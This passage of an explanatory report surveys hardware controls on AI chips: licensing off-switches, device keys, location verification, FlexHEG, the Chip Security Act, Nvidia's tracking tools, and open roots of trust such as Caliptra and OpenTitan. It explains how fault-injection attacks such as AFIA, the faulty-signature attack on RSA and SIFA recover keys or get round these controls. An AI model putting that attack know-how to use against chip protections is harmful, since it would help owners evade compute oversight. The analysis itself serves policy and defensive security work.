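10,000 × 40,000 = 400,000,000 transistors for 10,000 blocks

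400,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

This is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, not of its area, but they would be a small addition even if their share of the area were several times larger.

Petrie expects different problems. Thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could lock out a customer with a valid licence. The nonces also have to leave the chip. Petrie estimates that they take up about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny, but a company that keeps its data centre off the internet may object to any outgoing channel, since it could carry the company's own data. New hardware also takes years to design and manufacture, and more time to displace the chips already in use.

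### Variants that do store secrets

The main block stores no secret, but Petrie would add other kinds of block to the same chip, two of which do store secrets. The blocks would rest on different assumptions, so they would not all fail together if one method were broken. A large quantum computer might be able to work out a signing key from the public verification key, and cryptographers are still reviewing the algorithms meant to resist this. A government might also know of a weakness that it has not disclosed.

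One variant uses secret-key cryptography. The manufacturer writes a 256-bit key into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. The block sends a random nonce as before, and the authoriser uses AES-256 with the shared key to produce a licence for that nonce. Anyone who extracted a block's key could write licences for that block. Petrie proposes giving every block its own key, so that extracting one key doesn't unlock the other blocks.

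The other variant uses no cryptography at all. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has the same list. The nonce names 50 positions on the list, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. Every licence therefore gives away part of the secret. To slow the loss, Petrie would renew these licences monthly and allows for about 100 of them over five years. At worst they reveal

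100 × 50 = 5,000 bits

or half of the list. A new nonce would then ask for about 25 bits that the attacker had not seen, which leaves 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million combinations. With a delay of one second per attempt, trying them all would take about 388 days. That is very weak by the standards of cryptography, where designers aim for attacks that would never finish, but the block has to last only as long as the chip is worth using.

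A third variant uses no random numbers. The block builds each nonce from its identity number and a count of the licences used so far, which it stores in write-once memory. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of this memory. Nothing in the block is secret, but the count must be correct.

In a chip where some blocks store secrets and others require a signature, an attacker who extracted the secrets would still face the blocks that require a signature. The stored secrets are therefore an additional obstacle, and leaking them would not defeat the whole control.

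Every licensing scheme still depends on one secret, the authoriser's signing key. Anyone who steals it can license any chip that accepts its signatures. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The authoriser must also avoid losing the key, because the chips would stop permanently if every copy were lost. The design moves the secret from a chip held by the party it restrains to an institution that wants to protect it. This is a large improvement, but it makes a single key far more valuable than any key inside a chip.

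### Controls that need a device key

With a licence, the chip checks a message from the regulator, whereas many other proposed controls require the regulator to check a message from the chip. The regulator may be far away and sees only the message. If the chip could produce that message from public information, its owner could produce it too, on any computer, so the chip must hold a secret that the owner doesn't have.

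Location verification is the clearest case. O'Gara and colleagues describe servers in known places that each send the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a device key that no other chip has, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Indirect routes and network delays make the estimates rough. An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as suspicious.

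The timing shows only where the key is. If owners could read the device key, they could load it onto another chip in a permitted country and have that chip respond instead. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the method will succeed only if chips contain private keys that their owners cannot read, so the argument that there is no secret to extract does not apply to this method.

Reports on training runs also require the chip to keep a key secret. Meters on the chip would record a quantity such as clock cycles, and the chip would sign the readings with its device key. Anyone who had that key could sign any readings they liked. The meters must also be accurate, because a signature on a false reading is still valid.

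Limits on cluster size also depend on device keys. In one version that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, each accelerator checks another's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and refuses to connect to more than a set number of others. A regulator could adjust the cap remotely. Another approach is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give out the decryption keys only for permitted connections.

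The most ambitious of these designs is FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), which Petrie and others proposed. Ansari (2026) compares 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and describes FlexHEG as an additional "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. The processor could enforce licences with only a verification key. It would also encrypt and authenticate the AI chip's data and produce records that outsiders could verify, such as how much computation a training run used, and these jobs require secrets.

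FlexHEG benefits from depending on secrets, because erasing them is an effective way to shut down. If sensors detect an intrusion, the guarantee processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie's response for the off-switch is milder. He would add circuits that detect interference and reset the usage allowance, after which the owner needs a new licence.

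The off-switch could need a device key if its functions grew. Petrie suggests that later versions might keep an audit log, with each block attesting to the computations it had allowed. Each block would need a secret key to sign these statements, so the design would contain thousands of secrets and lose its main attraction, which is that it stores none.

### Which keys each design stores

The designs differ in what an attacker could gain by reading the chip and what they could gain only by changing it:

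| Design | Keys in the chip | What must stay secret | What must stay unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (Petrie) | verification keys of the regulator and the manufacturer | nothing | both keys, identity number, record of used licences, meter |
| Firmware licensing with attestation (Petrie) | the same, plus a device key | device key | the same, plus the reported values |
| Off-switch, main block (Petrie) | authoriser's verification key | nothing | verification key, nonce generator, usage allowance |
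| Off-switch, secret-key block (Petrie) | 256-bit key shared with the authoriser | shared key | shared key, nonce generator, usage allowance |
| Off-switch, block without cryptography (Petrie) | none, but 10,000 bits shared with the authoriser | the bits not yet revealed | shared bits, nonce generator, usage allowance |
| Location verification (O'Gara and colleagues) | device key | device key | the signing process |
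| Signed workload reports (O'Gara and colleagues) | device key | device key | meters |
| Cluster limits with an adjustable cap (O'Gara and colleagues) | device key, and a means of checking the regulator's orders | device key | the cap and the check on other chips |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor (Ansari) | secret keys for encryption and records, verification key for licences | the secret keys | verification key, usage records, rules |

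Licensing doesn't require the chip to store a secret, but every control that reports something to an outsider does. A regulator might well want both, because licensing alone gives it little information: a random nonce doesn't prove which chip produced it or where that chip is. Under the firmware design, the holder of a smuggled chip would have to apply falsely for licences. Petrie expects regulators to catch this by inspecting data centres and cutting off any chips that are missing.

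### When the check becomes the target

The main objection to these designs is that, even with no secret to steal, an attacker can try to make the chip skip the licence check or accept a false result. Petrie replies that the off-switch has thousands of blocks for this reason. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but here would have to defeat most of the blocks, on every chip, without damaging the logic that the blocks control. Petrie would also vary the timing of the checks so that a single disturbance could not affect them all at once.

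This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the blocks being independent in practice. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share any mistake in its design, which is another reason for Petrie to mix several kinds. The argument is also still theoretical. Ansari cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have no working prototypes, and classes both the off-switch and FlexHEG as needing research and development. The argument doesn't apply to the firmware design, because that design has one licence check per chip.

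Ansari compares the off-switch's distributed blocks with two other ways of metering an accelerator's use. The blocks are redundant, but they are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. FlexHEG's enclosed processor is easier to protect physically, but everything then depends on one component, and nobody has published how much passing all of the chip's traffic through it would reduce performance.

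The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that accelerators already contain. The H100, for example, counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and a designer could add a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Ansari recommends using existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification, which requires more assurance. The plan does not include the off-switch. The criticism that the off-switch's blocks are exposed seems too strong for the main design, because an attacker gains nothing by looking at them and would have to change something in thousands of places. The criticism does apply to the variants that store shared keys. An enclosed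 processor concentrates its secrets behind one barrier, so its value depends heavily on how good that barrier is.

Whichever design is chosen, it will take years to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

### The Chip Security Act

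US legislation has so far left the choice of mechanism open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who says they have no legal experience, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and its examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of about four options, which the Commerce Department would choose.

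An inspector who counts accelerators in a data centre needs no key in the chip, so the Act does not require a stored secret. But the Act is meant to reveal whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, which a licence check doesn't do. To find out remotely, the department would probably need signed replies and therefore device keys. The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. That favours audits and the security features of existing chips over anything that needs a new circuit. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

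The Act has come close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move by July 2026 to add it and two other export-control measures to the bill, which the Chinese government denounced. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited a Politico report. The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which again would allow a method without keys. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill then, and the Act was not law.

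### Nvidia's position

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has publicly objected to remote disablement but adopted another kind of control. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. This objection would apply to Petrie's off-switch even though the main block holds no secret. The design partly addresses the objection, because an outsider can't produce a valid licence without the authoriser's signing key. It does not address the customer's worry that the authoriser might refuse to renew the licence.

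Nvidia has been more accommodating on tracking. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed a report by *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the Act, that the Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool verifies the location and identity of customers' chips and already monitors more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia will also continue to check chips in person at customers' sites.

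The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The service uses cryptography separately, to check the chip's firmware and configuration. Nvidia explains in its technical description that a program on the server collects measurements of both, which the chip signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values every day, or on demand, and reports a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers these signed checks for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

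A chip needs a secret device key to sign such measurements. Nvidia's newer accelerators therefore already store the kind of secret that licensing can do without, and they are used in data centres that Nvidia's customers control.

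## The view that a protected security processor keeps the key out of reach

A secret device key in an accelerator can be less exposed than the key in a locked circuit. Logic locking spreads the key across ordinary logic, but a device key is used only in cryptographic calculations, such as signing a report. The designer can therefore confine it to the root of trust, a small block that signs messages on request and never releases the key.

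On this view, AFIA would fail against a device key because several of its assumptions don't hold. The attack needs test access to the chip's registers, a key that stays the same from one test to the next, and outputs that depend directly on single key bits. It also needs the netlist, but here a security processor offers less protection, because the best-documented designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are open source and so have to be secure even against an attacker who knows the circuit.

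The non-profit company lowRISC developed OpenTitan with partners. OpenTitan's circuit blocks already ship in commercial devices, and Caliptra reuses many of them, according to lowRISC's *Security IP*. Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre chips, including graphics processors and AI accelerators, and takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors to the specification. Both designs are candidates for usage controls, and Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends one of them for its guarantee processor.

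O'Gara and colleagues point out that because a separate cryptographic module is small, it is less likely than a large processor to have hidden flaws, and engineers have a better chance of proving that certain known attacks cannot work on it.

### A device key from manufacture to erasure

In Caliptra, the device key begins as a seed, a random 512-bit number. The chip can generate the seed itself or receive it from factory equipment. Generating it on the chip is safer because nobody outside has a chance to copy it. The manufacturer burns the seed into fuses and locks them against overwriting. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* places this step before the chip enters its production state. The chip derives a key pair from the seed and sends out only the public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate for that key, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can recognise the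 chip's signatures.

A fuse is a link that the manufacturer can permanently break with an electric current. An antifuse does the reverse, starting as an insulator and becoming a conductor. A physical unclonable function rebuilds the same key at each start from small random differences between the chip's components, instead of storing it. All three make the key hard to read while the power is off. However, the chip must still produce the key to use it, and Rahman and colleagues' optical probing exploits this step.

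Caliptra encrypts the seed before storing it in the fuses, but the decryption key is part of the circuit and is the same in every chip of the same class. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker can take one chip apart and extract the key unnoticed, and that designers should expect the key's value to fall to zero within "a number of quarters". Encryption therefore only delays an attacker. In the long run the seed is safe only if the fuses are physically hard to read, and CHIPS Alliance wants them shielded well enough that reading them destroys the chip.

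When the power comes on, hardware reads and decrypts the seed, derives the chip's first identity from it and immediately clears the seed. Firmware has no access to the secret fuses in production, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025). Firmware refers to the derived keys by handles that identify the stored key for the hardware to use. Firmware cannot access the keys, also according to slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2023).

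Caliptra then derives a chain of further secrets. If s₀ is the secret behind the chip's identity, the next two are

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state)

s₂ = a similar mix of s₁ and a hash of the main firmware

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret with other data and is practically impossible to reverse. The chip makes a signing key from each secret, and each key signs a certificate for the next. A remote party sends a nonce, receives it back signed, and traces the certificates to the manufacturer. Altered firmware has a different hash, so it produces different keys, and the change shows up in the certificates.

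The manufacturer or another authorised party permanently erases the seed by burning all the fuses that hold it. Each burnt fuse counts as 1, so the stored value becomes all ones. The provisioning guide prescribes this step for chips that reach the "scrap" state at the end of their lives.

A locking key stays unchanged in its registers for as long as the chip runs, while Caliptra's seed appears in readable form only briefly, at start-up. This makes optical probing harder but doesn't rule it out, because the signing keys derived from the seed have to stay available for longer.

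### Which assumptions each defence removes

The open designs describe several defences that bear on AFIA:

| Defence | What AFIA assumes | Documented for |
|---|---|---|
| No test access in production | the attacker can use the scan chain | OpenTitan, Caliptra |
| Clearing secrets on entry to test or debug mode | the key is still there after the switch to test mode | Caliptra |
| Splitting the key into random shares | a register holds a fixed key bit | OpenTitan |
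| Redundant encodings and integrity checks | a forced value goes unnoticed | OpenTitan, and Caliptra's life-cycle logic |
| Voltage and light sensors | fault equipment sets off no alarm | OpenTitan, as a recommendation |
| Alarms that disable the chip | the chip keeps working after a fault | OpenTitan |
| Limits on repeated attempts | the attacker can test as often as necessary | OpenTitan, for changes of life-cycle state |

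### Closed test access

AFIA depends on switching the chip into test mode while the key is still in its registers, which Caliptra prevents. If anyone turns on scan mode while the chip has power, the hardware clears its secrets, stored keys and unfinished cryptographic results. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, in debug mode it replaces the device secrets with dummy values (all ones for the seed). Designers must also keep the fuse controller's secret registers off the scan chain.

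OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the series of life-cycle states that OpenTitan relies on. All test and debug functions work during factory testing but are off in production. The chip records its state in one-time memory, so it cannot return to the earlier state. A manufacturer that needs to examine a faulty chip can reopen access with a secret token unique to that chip, but the hardware first erases the owner's data, and the chip can never go back into production. The manufacturer can also permanently disable this option.

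The chip also uses its life-cycle state to derive its keys, so its keys in a test state differ from its production keys. An attacker who got a production chip into a test state would have working test access, but only to the test-state keys.

Caliptra is more flexible, which helps customers who need to diagnose faults. An authorised party can use a digital signature to reopen debug access on a production chip, at up to eight levels of privilege, but the hardware wipes the secrets when this happens.

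Closed test access is the most convincing part of the case against AFIA, because it works even if the chip doesn't detect the fault. But attackers can then target the circuit that stores and enforces the life-cycle state. CHIPS Alliance requires redundancy against faults in that circuit. OpenTitan disables the chip's functions if the stored value doesn't match a valid state.

### Catching a forced value

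OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* start from much the same attacker model as AFIA. They tell designers to assume at first that an attacker can set any wire to any value. If defending against that is too much work, designers can concentrate on faults that force values to all zeros or all ones, since these are easier to produce.

One defence is to store each sensitive bit next to its opposite, so that a 1 becomes the pair 10 and a 0 becomes 01. A fault that forces both cells to 1 produces the invalid pair 11, so the chip can raise an alarm. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to force the two cells to opposite values. Designers can similarly protect control states by giving each one a code that differs from all the others in several bits. If "locked" is 0011 and "unlocked" is 1100, no single fault can turn one into the other. These checks make an attack much harder, but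 OpenTitan acknowledges that the best equipment can disturb two points in close succession.

Splitting the key into shares protects it in a different way. To hide a key bit k, the chip picks a random bit s₀ and computes a second share:

s₁ = k ⊕ s₀

Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever k is. As lowRISC explains, the chip calculates with the shares and combines them only at the end, so its power use and electromagnetic emissions reflect random values instead of the secret. This undermines AFIA's assumption that a register holds one fixed key bit, and it should also hinder optical probing. OpenTitan's AES block uses first-order masking, which protects against an attacker who observes one internal value at a time. Splitting a key doesn't by itself detect a forced value, so designers still need the checks.

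OpenTitan's cryptography library also checks its results. It verifies every ECDSA signature after producing it and decrypts data after encrypting it with AES, so a fault that corrupts the result should show up. According to OpenTitan's guidelines, however, a technique known as SIFA can get past conventional checks and detectors with a modest number of measurements.

A defence in the design files may also be missing from the finished chip. Design software removes unnecessary logic to save space, and it can remove a second copy of a correct value because the copy looks unnecessary. Both OpenTitan and lowRISC warn about this, and lowRISC considers testing before and after manufacture essential for products that need high assurance.

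### Sensors, alarms and repeated attempts

OpenTitan recommends sensors for abnormal voltage, laser light and damage to a protective mesh, but also explains why they are hard to use. A sensor has to react to a real attack without resetting the chip whenever conditions vary, and many sensors are too slow to stop a fast attack. Manufacturers sometimes include a fuse that disables a faulty sensor, and an attacker might try to use the same fuse. False alarms would be expensive in an AI data centre, and O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate could interrupt training on a cluster of thousands of chips.

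Caliptra had no such sensors when the security company NCC Group audited it for Microsoft in 30 person-days of work. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported that Caliptra's only defence against injected faults was a software check that the processor had not skipped a function. The check covered only part of the start-up code and did not protect values as the processor read them from memory. The developers fixed the vulnerabilities that the audit found. But Kisliakov and colleagues thought that software could only lower an attacker's success rate, and recommended hardware defences such as voltage sensors and circuits that detect timing errors, which would also help against clock disturbances.

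According to the OpenTitan project's overview, the chip's hardware can respond to an alarm without waiting for software. At the highest levels of severity, the chip behaves as if its manufacturer had scrapped it, but OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* says this lasts only until the next power cycle. An attack does not automatically put the chip into the permanent scrap state, which always requires a deliberate action. Caliptra's procedure for burning out the seed also needs an authorised command. Alarms in these designs can therefore stop an attack in progress, but the root secret survives in the fuses, and an owner who controls the power supply can restart the chip and try again.

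An accelerator with a usage control could in principle erase its key permanently when it detects tampering, as do the commercial security modules that O'Gara and colleagues point to. However, a false alarm would then destroy the identity of an expensive chip.

OpenTitan limits repeated attempts to change the chip's life-cycle state. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, it counts every attempt, including those that fail, and the chip has to restart after each one. This slows down anyone trying to guess an unlocking token, but it doesn't limit how often the owner can request a signature while disturbing the chip. Kisliakov and colleagues expect an attacker who has the device to keep trying until a fault works. Randomised timing and low success rates slow such an attacker down, but an owner has plenty of time.

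### What is public about accelerators

Much less is public about the accelerators themselves, and Petrie's paper on firmware licensing calls documentation of their security features "quite limited". The Nvidia product brief it quotes, for a version of the H100, describes secure boot, protection against old firmware and key revocation. A component that Nvidia calls the CEC device checks the firmware before letting the processor start.

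Together with Nvidia's account of its signed checks, this shows that some accelerators verify their firmware and that newer ones can sign statements about themselves. Public documents give much less detail about how these chips protect the signing key from faults. The detailed accounts of shares, redundant encodings and alarms come from the open designs. Nvidia may well use similar defences without publishing them, but a regulator could not rely on that without inspecting the chips.

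CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass checks made by a separate component on the circuit board, and considers a root of trust inside the main chip much harder to defeat. This is a reason not to rely on an external component alone for a usage control.

Caliptra may close some of the gap. CHIPS Alliance says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in cloud chips of their own design, and AMD in server products. Nvidia contributed to the specification, but that isn't evidence that any Nvidia accelerator contains Caliptra. The specification leaves physical countermeasures in the layout to the company that builds the chip, so two products with the same open design could differ considerably in their resistance to faults.

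### When the owner is the attacker

The main objection to this view is that designers built most of these protections for the chip's owner, whereas a usage control restricts the owner. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about hardware security in general. They argue that researchers need to establish how secure existing components are before anyone relies on them, because a usage control would make them much more attractive targets.

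OpenTitan's threat model, which Google's open hardware project Open Se Cura reproduces, includes faults from voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. But it also lists impersonation of the "silicon owner" as a threat, so the owner is one of the parties it protects. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* defines this owner as whoever may sign code for the chip to run. An accelerator's buyer who had that role could choose the code that runs next to the usage control. To prevent this, a manufacturer or regulator would have to keep the role or share it. Caliptra comes closer to what a usage control needs, because its own firmware must carry the manufacturer's signature as well as the owner's.

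Caliptra's identity system also favours the owner. A buyer can burn extra random bits into the fuses, which gives the chip a new identity that someone who copied the original seed before delivery could not imitate. CHIPS Alliance wants owners to rely less on the factory identity, because nobody can renew it. A regulator who deals with a chip only after its sale would have to rely on that factory identity, or register the newer one under conditions the owner could not manipulate.

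The designers did consider attackers who hold the chip. CHIPS Alliance describes someone in the supply chain who has "essentially unlimited time to glitch the chip", which is close to the position of a hostile owner. The supply-chain attacker has to pass the chip on in working order, so CHIPS Alliance gives priority to attacks that extract a secret without destroying the chip. An owner with thousands of accelerators, however, can sacrifice some of them if the keys are worth more than the hardware.

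Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, as laser attacks and optical probing usually do. An owner could take the accelerator to a laboratory and use these methods. The threat model includes faults injected from outside the package, but the specification lists countermeasures against them only as a "strong recommendation".

Experience with other chips may not settle the question either. Much of the research on resisting physical attacks concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing defences have been little tested on such chips. They suggest starting with FPGAs if manufacturers won't cooperate, although FPGA results would be open to some of the same doubts as the published attacks on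 logic locking.

The open designs give good reason to think that AFIA would not work unchanged on a device key, but they don't rule out that a determined owner could succeed with a different attack.

### What a certificate would establish

Independent testing could supply some of the missing evidence. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 3 requires a module to react safely to abnormal voltage and temperature, or to have passed tests under those conditions, and only level 4 explicitly requires protection against injected faults. A FIPS certificate below level 4 is therefore little evidence that a module can resist a laser attack.

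Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against a stated set of security claims, so its treatment of faults depends on those claims. The standard set for security chips, PP0084, covers attacks that make a chip malfunction by disturbing its operating conditions. A certificate based on PP0084 would be more relevant to a usage control than a general statement that a product complies with Common Criteria.

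OpenTitan says only that its life-cycle design "may support" the phases that PP0084 requires, and lowRISC says its blocks are designed to meet the requirements of both schemes. CHIPS Alliance treats certification as outside Caliptra's scope and doesn't think the root of trust needs its own certificate. It expects the question to arise when a cloud company wants to certify a larger system that depends on the chip's identity. In each case, the finished chip's maker would still have to submit it for testing.

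It is unclear whether the root of trust in any AI accelerator holds either certificate. O'Gara and colleagues propose new standards modelled on FIPS levels 3 and 4, with extra requirements for high-performance chips and for attacks that measure power use or emissions. They also propose routine audits to check compliance. A standard for usage controls would also have to specify that the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has many identical chips to practise on and does not need to return any of them intact.

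## Whether a key inside a cipher reveals itself as a key in locked logic does

These views first differ on a question of logic, which better equipment would not settle. A locking key bit drives a gate directly, whereas a device key feeds a calculation that cryptographers designed to hide it, such as a signature or a cipher. A cipher turns a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext). It hides its key from people who see correct results, but a fault can give the attacker incorrect ones. Zhong and colleagues themselves treat ciphers as an easier target than locked logic.

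### One changed bit in a lock and in a cipher

Because a wrong locking key leaves many outputs correct, an attacker has to choose inputs carefully to expose a key bit. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a logic cone of 100 inputs and a test pattern that leaves 70% of them free to take any value. The other 30 inputs must each have one particular value, so the chance that a random input fits the pattern is

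2⁷⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁰

or about one in a billion. Zhong and colleagues print 2³⁰/2¹⁰⁰, which is far smaller and seems to swap the fixed inputs with the free ones. Other patterns might expose the same bit, so the true chance could be higher than either figure. Their point stands all the same, because random inputs are a poor way to read a lock.

Ciphers behave in the opposite way because they have two properties that Claude Shannon recommended in 1949. Confusion makes the relation between key and ciphertext complicated, and diffusion spreads every small change across the whole result. AES mixes key material into the message in each of its 10, 12 or 14 rounds, so changing one key bit alters much of the ciphertext for practically any plaintext. Zhong and colleagues call this "trivial" to exploit. The attacker forces one key register at a time and compares the ciphertext with the normal one. If forcing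 a register to 1 leaves the ciphertext unchanged, the register already held a 1.

Zhong and colleagues say the novelty of AFIA is its use of test-generation software to find the right input. An attacker targeting a cipher doesn't need to search for one. The extra faults that hold masking bits fixed are also unnecessary, because every key bit influences every output and none can hide another.

Two more of AFIA's requirements don't apply to ciphers. Standard ciphers are public, so the attacker can predict their outputs without a netlist, although they still have to find the right part of the chip to disturb. The outputs leave the chip in normal use, so the attacker doesn't need the scan chain. Blocking test access therefore does little against an attack that uses the chip's ordinary outputs.

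### Faulty signatures and damaged keys

Cryptographers began using faults against keys more than a decade before EPIC introduced logic locking. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton first presented their work in 1997 and expanded it in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001). They treated the chip as a closed box that follows its normal protocol and occasionally makes a mistake. Their best-known result is that a single faulty signature can expose the signing key in RSA, a widely used signature scheme.

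An RSA key rests on two large secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To sign a message x, the chip computes

S = xᵈ mod N

where d is the secret signing key and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Most implementations do this calculation once with p and once with q and then combine the two results, which is about four times faster. Suppose that a fault spoils only the half that uses p. The correct signature S and the faulty one S′ then leave the same remainder when divided by q, but different remainders when divided by p. Their difference is a multiple of q alone, so

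gcd(S − S′, N) = q

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. With the toy values p = 5, q = 11 and N = 55, a correct signature of 8 and a faulty one of 19 differ by 11, which is q. Anyone who knows q can work out the signing key. Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the correct signature isn't needed if the attacker knows the message.

The attack works with any kind and number of errors in the affected half. It therefore requires much less control than AFIA, in which each masking bit must take a chosen value. But the result depends heavily on how the chip does the calculation. Without the shortcut, Boneh and colleagues needed around 1,000 faulty signatures for a key of the size then in use. Their attack on an identification protocol by Claus Schnorr took about 10,000 faulty runs. They knew of no physical experiments at the time. They mention that other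 researchers soon found fault attacks on the US Digital Signature Standard and on several elliptic-curve systems, the family that includes ECDSA.

*The next Stage of Differential Fault Analysis* (Biham and Shamir, 1996) describes an attack on the stored key. Biham and Shamir had already used differential fault analysis to extend fault attacks to most kinds of secret-key cipher. The new attack assumes that disturbing the memory turns 1s into 0s but hardly ever the reverse. Repeated mild stress would erase the key bit by bit until only zeros remained, and the ciphertext would change at each step. The attacker could then work backwards from the all-zero key to the original, one bit at a time. For a key of n bits, this takes at most on the order of n² encryptions. The attack works even if the cipher's design is secret, provided the chip accepts new keys.

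This is the closest precursor to AFIA because it relies on lasting faults in a stored key. Biham and Shamir had not tested it, and they thought key registers, unlike most permanent memory, were about equally likely to fail in either direction. Permanent faults may also ruin the chip.

### Learning from an unchanged result

An attacker can also learn from a fault that leaves the output unchanged. In safe-error analysis, the attacker disturbs a step whose result the chip might not use, and a correct output shows that the chip did not use it. *Secret External Encodings Do not Prevent Transient Fault Analysis* (Clavier, 2007) describes a related method, ineffective-fault analysis. The attacker forces an intermediate value to zero. If the output stays the same, the value was already zero, and enough such observations reveal the key.

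Clavier applied this to DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key, in a version that hid its true inputs and outputs from the attacker. In simulations, 50,000 faults typically left about 14 bits of uncertainty about the key, and 100,000 left about seven. The attack required exact timing and a simple software implementation, and Clavier didn't expect it to work on a dedicated DES circuit.

Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues removed most of these demands in *SIFA* (2018). Their statistical version requires only that a fault is more likely to take effect for some internal values than for others. The attacker keeps the correct ciphertexts from runs in which they attempted a fault. The internal values behind those ciphertexts are unevenly distributed, and the attacker sees this unevenness when testing the right guess for part of the key. Dobraunig and colleagues used cheap clock disturbances to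 recover keys from two software versions of AES and a hardware one, each with a defence against faults.

Jain and colleagues took the term "differential fault analysis" from this literature for their 2020 attack on logic locking, and they draw the same inference as Clavier from an unchanged output. The attacks on locking therefore add no new principle for ciphers, but they do add physical evidence. Ineffective-fault analysis requires the attacker to force small values reliably, which Dobraunig and colleagues remark that many researchers consider infeasible in practice. The laser experiments on key registers suggest that it can be done, at least on an FPGA.

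### What the usual defences stop

No single defence at the level of the algorithm stops every kind of fault analysis:

| Defence | What it is known to stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the calculation and comparing | simple attacks that need a faulty result | unchanged results, and faults in a stored value that both runs use |
| Verifying a signature before release | the single-fault attack on RSA | information carried by correct signatures |
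| Splitting values into random shares | Clavier's form of ineffective-fault analysis | the statistical form, against typical designs |
| Adding fresh randomness to each signature | the single-fault attack on RSA | some newer attacks on other schemes |
| Using a new key for each session | in principle, attacks that need many runs with one key | attacks on the long-term key |

Boneh and colleagues recommended that chips check every result before releasing it. If a faulty RSA signature never leaves the chip, the attacker has nothing to compare. Adi Shamir found a way to check both halves of an RSA signature with little extra computation. The chip includes the same small random number in the modulus for each half, then tests whether the two results agree modulo that number. This check doesn't cover the last step, which combines the halves.

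Repeating a calculation is a weaker check, because a fault in a stored value affects both runs alike and they agree on the same wrong answer. Boneh and colleagues make this argument about identification protocols, where the chip must store a temporary secret while it waits for a challenge. They recommend storing such values with extra bits that reveal errors. A key register has the same problem, which is a good reason for the integrity checks in OpenTitan. Verifying a signature with the public key should catch a damaged signing key, because the signature would not match.

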